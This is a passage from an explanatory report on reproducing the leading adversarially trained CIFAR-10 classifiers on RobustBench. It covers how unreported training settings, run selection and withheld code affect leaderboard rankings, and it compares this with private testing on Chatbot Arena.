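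Better images account for part of the improvement, which complicates the comparison with DeepMind. Researchers commonly measure the quality of generated images by FID, a distance between the generated and real images, where lower is better. DeepMind's million images had an FID of 3.15. When Wang and colleagues deliberately used a worse version of EDM, with an FID of 2.64, the WRN-28-10 still reached 61.92%, compared with DeepMind's 60.73%. So Rade's code did at least as well as the original with images only slightly better than DeepMind's.

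The benefit of CutMix, a technique that replaces part of one training image with part of another, seemed not to carry over. Rebuffi and colleagues credit it with raising robust accuracy from 63.58% to 64.20% on a WRN-70-16. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81% on a WRN-28-10, and they write that their findings on such techniques contradict earlier research. For CutMix, the two papers partly agree, because Rebuffi and colleagues saw a gain only on the WRN-70-16. On the WRN-28-10 with generated images, they measured 60.73% both with and without CutMix.

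Bartoldson and colleagues also followed Wang and colleagues' recipe, keeping the loss, number of attack steps and weight averaging, but they searched for new learning rates and batch sizes and used images from three generators. Within the computing budget of the 70.69% network, a smaller network, WRN-82-8, reached 71.59%. With a larger budget, they trained the WRN-94-16 that now leads the ranking.

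Their scaling laws are also evidence against brittleness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to five amounts of data, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images from network size, amount of data and image quality. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two sets of generated images that were not used in the fit. If small changes to the setup regularly lowered accuracy by several points, one smooth formula would not have worked so well. Bhavya Kailkhura co-wrote both this paper, which is one of the strongest successes, and the paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, whose rebuild failed.

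The recipe therefore doesn't seem brittle in its main settings, but it may depend on an implementation detail that Rade's code preserves and the timm version lost. Debenedetti and colleagues had read Rade's code, so experienced people can overlook such a detail, if it exists.

The closest match came when DeepMind researchers rebuilt other groups' networks. Before October 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network with extra data was a WRN-28-10 by Carmon and colleagues, who had published their 500,000 additional images. Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind trained the same kind of network on those images with their own JAX pipeline and got within 0.02 points of the original. They also came within half a point of a network by Rice and colleagues that used no extra data. They note that slight differences in image preparation and initial weights may remain.

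| Who rebuilt it | Original | Code used for the rebuild | Original score | Rebuilt score | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gowal, Qin and colleagues | Carmon and colleagues, WRN-28-10, 500,000 collected images | DeepMind's JAX pipeline | 59.47% | 59.45% | −0.02 |
| Gowal, Qin and colleagues | Rice and colleagues, WRN-34-20, no extra data | DeepMind's JAX pipeline | 53.38% | 52.91% | −0.47 |
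| Wang and colleagues | DeepMind's baseline, WRN-28-10, no extra data | Rade's PyTorch code | 54.44% (average of ten) | 54.37% | −0.07 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | DeepMind, WRN-70-16, a million generated images | New code based on timm | 63.58% | 59.92% | −3.66 |

Four comparisons are too few to estimate a success rate, and the sample is probably biased toward successes. In the three successful cases, the rebuild was the starting point for a paper about an improvement. A group that cannot match its baseline may never write that paper, or may quietly copy the published number instead of reporting its own. Debenedetti and colleagues were unusual in devoting a section to their failed rebuild.

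The table also includes no successful rebuild as difficult as the one that failed. The three close matches used smaller networks and no generated images. The larger networks trained by Wang and colleagues and by Bartoldson and colleagues beat DeepMind's scores using better images. This is good evidence that the general approach works, but it does not confirm the 63.58% figure.

### Attempts since 2025

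No group seems to have published a like-for-like rebuild of a top-ten CIFAR-10 entry in 2025 or 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, from February 2026, extends adversarial training with diffusion models by adding a training signal that aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model. It reports consistent improvements across settings and datasets but does not test whether an earlier entry can be rebuilt.

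The computing time needed for retraining is a serious obstacle to rebuilding leading entries, even when the code is public. Wang and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues both link to public code for their entries, which ranked first, third, fifth and tenth in April 2026. Debenedetti and colleagues put 400 epochs of ten-step TRADES on a large network at more than 16 days on a machine with four V100 GPUs. At that speed, the 2,000 epochs used to train the fifth-ranked network would take more than 80 days, and a second run to measure how much the result varies by chance would take another 80.

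## How far can unreported training choices move a score?

A single unreported training choice could make a rebuild miss a published score by 3.66 percentage points, even when nobody can find the cause. Several groups have trained the same kind of network many times, changing one setting each time. Most of the settings they tried move robust accuracy by about a point or less. A few, including weight decay, the learning-rate schedule and the choice of checkpoint, can move it by three to eight points, which is more than the gain from many new methods.

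### How much identical runs differ

Two runs of the same pipeline produce different networks because the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting points of the training attacks are random. Researchers measure the effect by repeating the training with several random seeds.

Besides the DeepMind groups and Wang and colleagues, at least three other groups have done this. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, ran TRADES five times at each of two almost identical perturbation limits. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of adversarial training with Mądry and colleagues' original objective. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) covers single-step training, which needs less compute because its training attack takes only one step.

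| Source | What they trained | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gowal and colleagues | Plain, WRN-28-10, no extra data | 10 | 0.23 |
| Gowal and colleagues | Plain, WRN-28-10, 500,000 collected images | 10 | 0.25 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-28-10, no extra data | 10 | 0.39 |
| Pang and colleagues | TRADES, WRN-34-10, limit 8/255 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Pang and colleagues | TRADES, WRN-34-10, limit 0.031 | 5 | 0.24 |
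| *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* | Plain, ResNet-18 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10, a million generated images | 5 | 0.12 |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting* | Three single-step methods, WRN-28-10 | 3 each | 0.24 to 0.58 |

The two standard deviations from Pang and colleagues differ by a factor of more than two, although the perturbation limits are nearly equal (8/255 is 0.0314), so five runs give only a rough estimate. A typical standard deviation is about 0.25 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, and chance alone will rarely produce a difference above 0.7 points. Most of the experiments below compare one or two runs per setting, so this figure is useful for judging their results.

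### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Training for longer can reduce the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network on test images. In ordinary training, test accuracy rarely gets worse, so people usually train for as long as they can. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and lowered the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust test accuracy under a 10-step attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the network kept getting better on attacked training images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

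The two figures come from the same run with the same settings, so the choice of checkpoint alone changed the score by 8.2 points. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, the score fell by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 points on ImageNet.

Keeping the checkpoint from around the peak is called early stopping. With it, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Zhang and colleagues had measured 56.6% for TRADES under the same attack. TRADES also depended on early stopping, because its code ends training one epoch after the learning rate drops. When Rice and colleagues ran that code to convergence, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost every recent improvement on plain adversarial training.

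Picking the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images uses information that should stay hidden until the end. The advantage was small for a ResNet-18 trained by Rice and colleagues, which scored 53.3% when they chose the checkpoint this way and 53.1% when they chose it using 1,000 images set aside from the training data.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) suggests that robust accuracy declines late in training because the network seems to memorise noise in images that teach it nothing useful. When the labels of the training images that the paper classes as unlearnable were shuffled, the network still fit the wrong labels with nearly 100% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy on the test set rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images badly damaged test performance.

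### Settings that differed from paper to paper

Pang and colleagues noticed that early stopping could not explain why plain adversarial training had caught up with TRADES if TRADES had also stopped early. They therefore compared the settings used for 21 methods published between 2018 and 2020, taking the settings from the papers or, where necessary, from the code. They could link to code for 18 of the 21.

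Across the methods, learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes from 32 to 256 images. Only two methods stopped training early. Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update, was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

Pang and colleagues then measured the effect of such differences by training networks on CIFAR-10 without extra data, changing one setting at a time. They kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under a 10-step attack. For a WRN-34-10 with plain adversarial training, the three weight-decay values gave AutoAttack accuracies of 46.43%, 48.72% and 52.19%, a range of 5.76 points. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 85.87% and 86.14%, so checking it alone would not reveal that a rebuild had used the wrong weight decay.

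They repeated part of the test with TRADES, which makes it possible to separate the method from the setting:

| WRN-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES beats plain adversarial training by 1.6 to 2.2 points. But Zhang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002 for TRADES, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain adversarial training. With those settings, plain training is 1.25 points ahead, and swapping the two values puts TRADES 5.11 points ahead. Rice and colleagues were right that much of the apparent progress came from how people trained their baselines, but they went too far in suggesting that TRADES added nothing.

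Comparing the released models is even more misleading. Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44% and Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network has 53.08%, but most of that difference of about nine points seems to come from things other than the TRADES loss.

A baseline's weight decay can change how large a new method's improvement appears. When Pang and colleagues wrote their paper, the best published methods that used no extra data scored between 52.84% and 53.74%. Plain adversarial training of a WRN-34-20 scored 53.26% with a weight decay of 0.0005, but only 49.03% with 0.0002. The best of those methods therefore beat the plain baseline by 0.5 or 4.7 points, depending on the baseline's weight decay.

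Pang and colleagues changed only the weight decay in TRADES and reached 54.39% with a WRN-34-20, overtaking all of those methods. However, their own comparisons exaggerate the improvement over the original TRADES model. At a limit of 0.031, they got 51.85% with the original weight decay and 54.64% with the new one, but the model that Zhang and colleagues released scores 53.08%. The average of Pang and colleagues' five runs is only 1.2 points higher than the released model's score.

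Several other settings mattered too:

- **Batch size.** Increasing it from 128 to 512 images lowered a WRN-34-10's accuracy under the 10-step attack from 56.60% to 50.17%. When they also multiplied the learning rate by four, accuracy fell only to 55.49%. Reporting one of the two numbers without the other is therefore not much help.
- **Optimiser.** Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam, another common rule for updating the weights, cost 5.7 points of AutoAttack accuracy on the same network. They tried only one learning rate for Adam, so tuning might recover some of this.
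- **Strength of the training attack.** One published trick ends the training attack early on some images. It lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2.0 to 2.8 points on the WRN-34-10 but changed accuracy under the 10-step attack by about a point at most, so a group using only the weaker test could easily miss the damage.
- **Label smoothing and warm-up.** Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence, added at most 0.8 points. Raising the learning rate or perturbation limit gradually at the start made no clear difference.

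People can often find the batch-normalisation mode only in the code. During the search for a training perturbation, the network's batch-normalisation layers can use the statistics of the current batch (training mode) or running averages (evaluation mode). TRADES used evaluation mode, whereas Rice and colleagues used training mode. Across six architectures with plain adversarial training, switching to evaluation mode changed AutoAttack accuracy by −0.34 to +0.24 points, within the variation between seeds, and raised ordinary accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. With TRADES, the change in AutoAttack accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +1.1 points.

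### The same change can have a different effect elsewhere

In DeepMind's 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues ran similar experiments on a WRN-28-10, with and without Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 collected images. Their baseline, plain adversarial training with early stopping, averaged 50.80% without the images and 58.41% with them. The result for each change comes from the better of two networks.

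| Change from the baseline | Effect without extra data (points) | Effect with collected images (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging (decay rate 0.995) | +1.30 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation function instead of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| Larger network (WRN-46-20) | +2.44 | +2.73 |
| Smooth (cosine) learning-rate schedule instead of two sudden drops | −3.31 | −0.54 |
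| Twice as many epochs | −0.64 | −1.43 |
| 4 attack steps in training instead of 10 | −2.89 | −2.92 |
| Weight decay 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | −0.08 | −1.01 |
| No weight decay | −5.06 | −4.83 |

Small improvements can add up. Without extra data, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy on a WRN-34-20 from 52.91% to 56.82% by combining TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a batch size of 512. The four separate effects on the smaller network sum to almost exactly the same 3.9 points. This agreement is partly luck, since Pang and colleagues found that the effects of their own tricks did not simply add up.

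Naming a technique without its settings is also not always enough to reproduce a score. With the collected images, weight averaging at a decay rate of 0.995 raised robust accuracy to 59.14%. A rate of 0.999, which gives more influence to weights from earlier in training, gave 57.16%, lower than with no averaging.

Debenedetti and colleagues apparently used the GELU activation in their failed rebuild, whereas DeepMind had used SiLU. With the collected images, Gowal and colleagues measured 59.37% for GELU and 59.54% for SiLU. Unless the effect is much larger in bigger networks, that substitution explains very little of the 3.66-point gap.

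The weight-decay result is the most surprising. Reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 when training without extra data lowered the score by 5.76 points in Pang and colleagues' experiment but by only 0.08 in Gowal and colleagues'. The reported setups were similar. Both used plain adversarial training, batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1 that first dropped after 100 epochs, and both kept an early checkpoint. The networks had different depths (34 and 28 layers), but this seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

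The two groups' results may differ because of how each chose its checkpoint. Pang and colleagues observed that networks with low weight decay overfit earlier, so a group could easily miss their best checkpoint. But when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate much sooner to avoid this, those networks were still less robust. Neither group has explained the disagreement. Since both have now released training code, someone could settle it by swapping components between the two pipelines one at a time.

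For now, nobody can correct a reproduced score by adding a published figure for the incorrect setting, because weight decay, for example, may add six points in one pipeline and none in another.

### Which settings predicted the scores of 320 networks

The experiments above change one setting and leave the others alone, so they say little about combinations. Debenedetti and colleagues varied several settings together:

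- four network sizes;
- two activation functions (ReLU and GELU);
- two losses (plain and TRADES);
- five numbers of attack steps, from 1 to 10;
- a million generated images or none;
- 100 epochs without weight averaging, or 400 epochs with it.

These options give 320 combinations, and they trained 320 networks, so they apparently ran every combination once. They then used 70% of the networks to fit a statistical model (gradient-boosted regression trees) that predicts AutoAttack accuracy from the settings. Its predictions for the remaining 30% were accurate, but this is less impressive when the grid is complete, because most of the held-out networks differ in only one setting from some network used in the fit.

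The three settings that contributed most to the predictions were the use of generated images, the loss and the number of parameters. Without generated images, scores varied widely depending on the loss and weight averaging. When training included generated images, those two choices mattered less and the number of parameters mattered more.

Debenedetti and colleagues did not test why, but robust overfitting is a plausible reason. Without extra data, a network that runs for 400 epochs trains on each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images 400 times and can memorise them, so techniques that limit memorisation help a lot. Adding a million generated images makes memorisation harder, so those techniques help less, and a larger network can make use of the added variety.

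The results from Gowal and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. With extra collected images, the effects of weight averaging and the learning-rate schedule shrank as expected, but the benefit of TRADES stayed almost the same, and the effects of SiLU and weight decay grew.

The analysis also cannot separate the effect of weight averaging from that of longer training, because every network with weight averaging trained for four times as long as those without it. It did not include weight decay, learning rate or batch size as inputs. The network that fell 3.66 points short matched DeepMind's published description on nearly all of the inputs, so most of the shortfall probably came from something the analysis left out.

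### Do the lessons hold for today's top models?

Most of the numbers above are from 2020, before anyone had trained on tens of millions of generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* still treats Wang and colleagues' 2023 recipe as the state of the art and calls it arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

Stopping at the right moment probably matters much less for today's leading models than it did in 2020, while the total length of training matters more. Gowal and colleagues lost 1.43 points when they trained on 500,000 collected images for 800 epochs instead of 400. Wang and colleagues used 20 million generated images and gained 3.62 points by going from 400 epochs to 2,400. In the runs behind their scaling laws, Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough images that the network rarely saw the same one twice.

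Robust overfitting still occurs in training without extra data. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows it on CIFAR-10, where it is severe at larger perturbation limits and much milder at 2/255. The choice of checkpoint therefore still affects scores in the many papers that test new ideas on small networks and the original 50,000 training images.

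The leading recipes have also become more alike. Bartoldson and colleagues kept most of Wang and colleagues' settings, including a weight decay of 0.0005, the value that did best in both 2020 studies. Using the same settings removes one source of unfair comparisons.

A recipe that works at one scale may need different settings at another. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the best learning rate and batch size depended on the amount of data. They used a learning rate of 0.3 and a batch size of 1,024 for up to 10 million images, but 0.1 and 2,048 for 300 million. Someone who copied the first pair into the larger run would set the learning rate three times too high. Both pairs are in the paper, so a reader can avoid this particular mistake without seeing the code.

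Nobody seems to have repeated the one-setting-at-a-time tests on these recipes in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns weaker attackers. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) studies transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on a different network, and query attacks, which use only the target's outputs. In one experiment on an ensemble, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 67% to 48% but raised it against query attacks from 34% to 45%. RobustBench assumes a stronger attacker who knows the weights, so these figures do not carry over, but they are a recent example of weight decay strongly affecting robustness.

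Some newer papers control and report these settings. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay for its own method and the baselines. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) lists all three for its robust networks, along with the training length, the learning-rate drops and the rule for choosing the checkpoint.

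The older effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to today's top models, especially for early stopping and the learning-rate schedule. The general warning still applies, because the change in weight decay lowered the score by one point in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, even with extra data, and eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in RobustBench's top ten are smaller than that.

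The last column of this table is a rough judgement based on the papers discussed so far, because no survey has counted how often papers report each setting.

| Setting | Measured effect on robust accuracy | Do papers usually report it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of checkpoint | 8.2 points between the best and final checkpoints without extra data; probably much less with millions of generated images | Often incompletely |
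| Weight decay, 0.0001 or 0.0005 | 0.1 to 5.8 points without extra data; 1.0 with collected images | Usually now; sometimes only in code in older work |
| Learning-rate schedule, smooth or stepped | 3.3 points without extra data; 0.5 with collected images | Usually |
| Batch size, 128 or 512 | 6.4 points with a fixed learning rate; about 1 when the learning rate changes too | Usually |
| Optimiser, SGD or Adam | 5.7 points, with little tuning of Adam | Usually |
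| Batch-normalisation mode during the training attack | Up to 0.3 points with plain training; up to 1.1 with TRADES | Rarely; often only in code |
| Number of training attack steps, 4 or 10 | 2.9 points | Usually |
| Loss, plain or TRADES | 1.0 to 2.2 points with other settings equal | Almost always |
| Weight averaging | Gain of 0.7 to 1.3 points at a good decay rate; loss of 1.3 at a bad one with collected images | Usually, though not always with the decay rate |
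| Activation function, ReLU or SiLU | 0.6 to 1.1 points | Usually |
| Network size, WRN-28-10 or WRN-46-20 | 2.4 to 2.7 points | Almost always; RobustBench lists it |
| Training length, 400 or 2,400 epochs | 3.6 points with 20 million generated images | Usually, but two DeepMind papers disagree about one network |
| Random seed | Standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.6 points | Seldom; many papers give a single run |

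## When does withheld training code make a ranking unfair?

Undisclosed settings can move a score by more than the gap between neighbouring entries, but whether that makes the ranking unfair depends on what readers use it to compare. Scores that the maintainers measured themselves are equally valid for comparing finished networks, whether or not the training code is public. But if readers are comparing training methods, a higher rank should mean that the method does better with the same data, computation and architecture. Without the training pipeline, nobody else can determine how much of a lead came from the method rather than from more data, more computation or a lucky run.

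Leaderboard maintainers have described both purposes. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better answer. LMArena writes in its reply to critics, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Croce and colleagues hope that RobustBench will show which ideas for training robust models are the most successful, which concerns methods. But they also built the Model Zoo so that people could download and use the networks.

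In *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), Ethayarajh and Jurafsky criticise language-processing leaderboards for assuming that everyone values the same thing. They want leaderboards to require practical statistics about each model so that users can re-rank the entries themselves. Users of robustness leaderboards also have different needs. Someone who needs a CIFAR-10 classifier can measure its robustness, size and speed from the checkpoint. Someone who wants a robust classifier for medical scans can't use a CIFAR-10 model, and needs to know which training method to copy and what it costs.

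### Ranking models

Checkpoints provide much of what is needed to rank models. DeepMind's best network of October 2020 was more than six points ahead of the previous record, and its training code followed about nine months later. A rule requiring code would have kept the network off the leaderboard until then, even though anyone could download and attack it. Readers would have had a less accurate view of how robust the best networks were.

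This argument is weaker for private submissions, because users gain little from knowing that the best model is unavailable to them. It also holds only if the training data excluded the test images. A network trained on them would probably score higher, and running AutoAttack would not show why. CIFAR-10's images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same collection that several groups searched for extra data, so those groups had to filter out the test images. There is no sign that any of them failed to do so, but outsiders can check only if they have the added images.

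Small leads are also less certain than they look when scores are given to two decimal places. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a robust accuracy of 71.70% on CIFAR-10, when the leading entry had 71.07%. The difference of 0.63 percentage points is 63 of the 10,000 test images. The lead is solid on this test set, since repeated runs of AutoAttack differ by only a couple of images. But people usually want to know which network would do better on new images of the same kind, and the test set is only a sample of those.

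If each network had faced its own random sample of 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7170\times 0.2830 + 0.7107\times 0.2893}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0064,$$

or 0.64 points, about as large as the lead itself.

In fact both networks face the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Only the images that exactly one of them gets right can affect the gap. If $d$ is the share of such images, $g$ the gap and $n$ the number of images, the standard error is

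$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}.$$

| Assumption | Standard error (points) | Lead in standard errors | How often two equally good networks would differ this much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate samples of images | 0.64 | 1.0 | About 1 time in 3 |
| Same images, networks differ on 20% | 0.45 | 1.4 | About 1 time in 6 |
| Same images, networks differ on 5% | 0.22 | 2.8 | About 1 time in 200 |

The lead is larger than two standard errors only if the networks differ on fewer than about 10% of the images. Anyone can count these images using the two public checkpoints, and the training code would not help.

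### Picking the best run

Suppose a group trains the same pipeline ten times and submits the best network. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of ten will on average score 0.46 points (1.54 standard deviations) above the mean. The best of two would average 0.17 points above the mean, and the best of fifty 0.67. The standard deviation of 0.3 is illustrative, but it is close to the spreads that several groups have measured.

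An advantage of 0.46 points is enough to change ranks. In April 2026, three of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in RobustBench's top ten were smaller than that. A reader who has only the checkpoint cannot detect the advantage. An outsider with the training pipeline could train four networks and average their scores. The average would have a standard error of 0.15 points, so a shortfall of 0.46 would be hard to attribute to chance.

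It might seem that this matters only for ranking methods, since a group is entitled to submit its best network. But part of the variation between runs is luck with the test images. Suppose two runs of the same pipeline are equally good in general but differ on 10% of images. Their scores on 10,000 images would then vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{2\times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022,$$

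or 0.22 points each. That is more than half of the variance in the example, so more than half of the 0.46 points would disappear on new images. The submitted network would be slightly better than its siblings, but not by as much as its score suggests.

The best-documented dispute over this kind of selection concerns chatbots. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which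 competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is simple and hard to fault.

LMArena replied that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise. LMArena makes a better point about the size of the advantage, which it estimates at about 11 rating points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It expects the advantage to shrink to zero as new votes dilute the luck in the early ones. It also objects that Singh and colleagues chose the variance in a simulation that showed much larger gains, which is a good reason to rely on the real experiment instead.

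Chatbot Arena still allows private testing but now labels the scores it affects. Its policy dated April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets all providers test several unreleased versions of a model. If a provider releases one of them, Arena marks that version's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model.

Unlike Chatbot Arena, which collects new votes, RobustBench always uses the same CIFAR-10 test images, so a score raised by luck on those images stays raised for as long as the entry is listed. Private testing is also unlimited. Because the images and AutoAttack are public, a group can score a hundred networks on its own machines and submit one. Chatbot Arena's critics complained that some companies had better access to private tests than others. Everyone has the same access on RobustBench, but only groups with a lot of computing power can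 make much use of it.

Groups can also use the test images to choose a setting or, as Debenedetti and colleagues did, a checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint this way probably helps only a little, since the benefit was just 0.2 points in Rice and colleagues' test.

*MeanSparse* reports enough results to estimate how much choosing a setting on the test images raises accuracy. Its operator flattens features within $\alpha$ standard deviations of their average, and the user has to choose $\alpha$. The paper gives accuracy under APGD-CE for eight values of $\alpha$, on both training and test images. For the RaWRN-70-16 network, choosing $\alpha$ on the training images gives 0.20, with 74.52% accuracy on the test images. Choosing it on the test images gives 0.25, with 74.74% accuracy, which would add 0.22 points to a total gain of 0.87. For a WRN-70-16, it would add 0.20 points to a gain of 0.67.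 Most of the measured gain therefore does not depend on choosing $\alpha$ on the test images, and readers can check this because the paper reports all eight values.

### First place with someone else's weights

*MeanSparse* and Chen et al. both reached the top of a CIFAR-10 comparison without training a network, by inserting a new operation into a checkpoint that another group had published.

Chen and colleagues use an operation called a forged function, which sets a number inside the network to zero if its absolute value is below a threshold. For their record model, the threshold in each layer is 1/256 of the largest value seen there when they ran the training images through the network. They argue that zeroing small values limits how much the next layer can amplify a small change to the image. Finding the thresholds takes one pass over the training images, typically a few minutes.

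| Original network | Original AutoAttack accuracy | Added operation | New AutoAttack accuracy | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-70-16 by Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | Chen and colleagues | 71.70% | 1.01 |
| WRN-70-16 by Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | *MeanSparse* | 71.41% | 0.72 |
| RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | *MeanSparse* | 72.08% | 1.01 |
| WRN-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | *MeanSparse* | 75.28% | 1.57 |

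In every row, the original training accounts for almost all of the robust accuracy. *MeanSparse* also reports that its operator does not help networks that had only ordinary training, so the technique depends on adversarial training done by others. The technique's pass over the training images took 95 seconds for the WRN-70-16, a network that would take months to train on a four-GPU machine. A reader who sees only the rank might mistake the added operation, a small adjustment to the best defence available, for the defence itself.

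Still, these entries are easier to interpret than most, because the original network is on the leaderboard too. Readers can even use the first two rows to compare two ideas on what appears to be the same checkpoint, with identical training data, computation and architecture.

The gains themselves are less certain. *MeanSparse* acknowledges that its operator masks gradients but cites improved results against attacks that do not use gradients. However, the BPDA attack turned MeanSparse's gain on the WRN-94-16 into a loss.

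The forged function also has a zero gradient wherever it outputs zero. Chen and colleagues ran several checks and concluded that it does not mask gradients, but one of their results suggests otherwise. With the largest of three thresholds, a network by Wu and colleagues improved from 58.98% to 80.92% under the CW attack, a standard attack that uses gradients, but only from 60.04% to 61.96% under AutoAttack. The CW attack had been about as strong as AutoAttack and was now 19 points weaker, which suggests that the gradients had become less useful. With the smallest threshold, which the record model uses, the two attacks were within a point of each other. An attack designed for the forged function would be a better test than any of these.

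Chen and colleagues also treated the leaderboard as a substitute for documentation. On the NeurIPS checklist for authors, they answered "NA" to the question about open access to data and code, although the guidelines reserve that answer for papers without experiments that require code. They explained that they would submit the architecture and weights to RobustBench, and that these would become public once RobustBench had certified the results. They also answered "NA" about computing resources and error bars, partly on the grounds that RobustBench's evaluation is standardised. But a standardised evaluation of one network does not show how much the method's results vary or how the authors chose the threshold.

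A model with a score of 71.70% would have ranked third on RobustBench in April 2026, but the top ten included no model with that score. Either its authors never submitted it or the maintainers did not list it.

Withheld code is a more serious problem when it is harder to replace, so the missing code does little harm in this case. The paper gives the algorithm in ten lines, along with the insertion point and the threshold, and the original weights are public. A competent programmer could probably rebuild the model in a day or two. A full training pipeline is harder to rebuild, and Debenedetti and colleagues' attempt fell 3.66 points short even though they could read the original code.

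### Unequal data, architecture and computation

Publishing every training pipeline would not be enough to make RobustBench a fair ranking of methods, because the same method can appear at more than one rank. Wang and colleagues have two models in the top ten that use the same method. A WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images is fifth, and a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million is tenth, 3.38 points lower.

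The ninth and tenth entries come closest to a fair comparison of two methods. Both are WRN-28-10 networks trained with 20 million generated images. Their scores differ by 0.42 points, slightly less than a group could expect to gain by submitting the best of ten runs in the example above. To find out which method is better, someone would have to train several networks with each pipeline.

The leaderboard handles extra data better than any other inequality. Croce and colleagues label it because it gives "a clear advantage" in both ordinary and robust accuracy. It added almost nine points to DeepMind's result in October 2020. By Bunzel's count, the label applies to 26.5% of the models on the main CIFAR-10 track, 23.7% on CIFAR-100 and only one of the 30 models on ImageNet. Readers can sort entries by this label, though the label seems to leave out generated images.

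The leaderboard also partly addresses differences in architecture. Croce and colleagues suggest searching for entries with the same architecture when comparing methods. They warn that some groups pursue other goals alongside robustness, such as a compact network or training that uses little compute, and they note this under the paper titles. So the maintainers never claimed that readers could compare methods by rank alone.

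There is no such remedy for the computation used in training. Debenedetti and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the RobustBench paper, point out that none of the popular robustness benchmarks take it into account. They also note that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets.

Training a large network once takes more than 16 days on a machine with four V100 GPUs, so ten runs would take more than five months. Debenedetti and colleagues give this as their reason for not reporting confidence intervals. A laboratory with fifty such machines could finish the ten runs in just over two weeks, submit the best one, and use the remaining machines to try other settings.

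Publishing the code does not remove this advantage, because a university group with one machine still cannot repeat the run. But the group can use the code at a smaller scale, for example by training a ResNet-18 with and without the new idea while keeping the rest of the published setup. Withholding the code rules out this experiment. The small-scale results would need some caution, since a technique can help a large network and do nothing for a small one, as Rebuffi and colleagues found with CutMix.

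A different approach is to report how well a method performs for each amount of computation. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues argue that test scores alone cannot establish which of two language-processing models is better. They propose plotting the best validation accuracy a researcher should expect after one training run, two runs, and so on. When they did this for several published results, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy ranged from hours to weeks.

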